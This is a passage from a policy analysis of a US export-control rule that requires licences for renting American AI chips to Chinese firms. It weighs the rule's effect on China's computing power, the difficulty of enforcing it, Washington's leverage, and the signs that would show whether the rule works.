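The amount of computing power at stake justifies the rule better than its legal logic does. Rental may be Chinese firms' largest source of computing power, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will prevent Huawei from replacing most of it in the next year or two. The rule should also cost American companies little while AI chips are scarce and other customers will rent them. Licensing could even give BIS some of the control that advocates of rental wanted. BIS can find out who the customer is, attach conditions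 and refuse anyone with military links, which it could seldom do when a Chinese company signed a contract with an operator in Johor.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Nvidia's business in Malaysia, argues that the US government chose the system it now condemns and had good reasons for it. The history gives this argument some support, since BIS's 2022 and 2023 restrictions on AI chips did not cover rentals. Operators and banks then invested billions of dollars on the assumption that rentals were legal, and some may hesitate to rely on Washington's assurances again.

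The rule also fits awkwardly with the H200 policy. Under the January 2026 terms (Federal Register, 2026), Alibaba could more easily buy an H200 for Shanghai, where nobody can take it back, than for Singapore. BIS now reviews large rentals in Singapore case by case as well, although the operator there could end Alibaba's access.

Enforcement will be difficult because the rule depends heavily on what sellers and operators know. Controls on equipment for named Chinese fabs have failed to stop some shipments for the same reason, and a shell company can rent chips more easily than it can install a lithography machine. The requirement for the five countries is simpler to enforce, since a seller only has to know where the chips are going. But it also burdens buyers with no connection to China, whose applications BIS will have to process.

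The loss of leverage is harder to judge. Tan warned that Washington could cut off rental only once, and the rule may have used up much of that threat. Licences preserve some leverage because Washington can later take them away. BIS will keep that leverage only if it grants more than a few, but if it approves nearly everyone, the rule will do little to limit China's computing power.

### What the rule will test

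The rule is the first large test of whether Chinese firms' dependence on American chips gives Washington influence, as advocates of renting expected. Signs of influence would include Chinese developers accepting inspections or limits on training in return for licences, or Beijing making concessions to get those licences approved. BIS did not say in its press release what it wanted in return. It described the rule as a way to stop circumvention. If China makes a concession, it will be hard to tell whether access to rented chips was the reason, because the two governments are also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths.

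Slower releases from Moonshot or Alibaba would show that the companies had depended on rented chips, but not that Washington could get anything in exchange. The companies could also slow down for other reasons, including a shortage of H200s, which Nvidia stopped shipping to China two days before the rule took effect.

The other test is whether losing access to rented US chips makes Chinese fabs grow faster. New orders for Huawei's chips would be weak evidence at first, because Huawei already had more orders than it could fill. Higher prices, advance payments to CXMT or new investment in HBM would be better early evidence. Any increase in output would come later. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from a memory wafer to a finished chip, so a chip that Huawei started because of the rule would not be ready until about April 2027, and chips from a new production line would take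 much longer.

Even then, the effect could be too small to see. In the invented example, Chinese chip output grows by 20 percent a year if the US allows rental and 25 percent if it forbids rental. After one year, the difference in output is 4 percent, while outside estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differed by a factor of four. After five years, the difference is 23 percent, but by then the MATCH Act, if it passes, will also have changed how fast Chinese fabs can grow.
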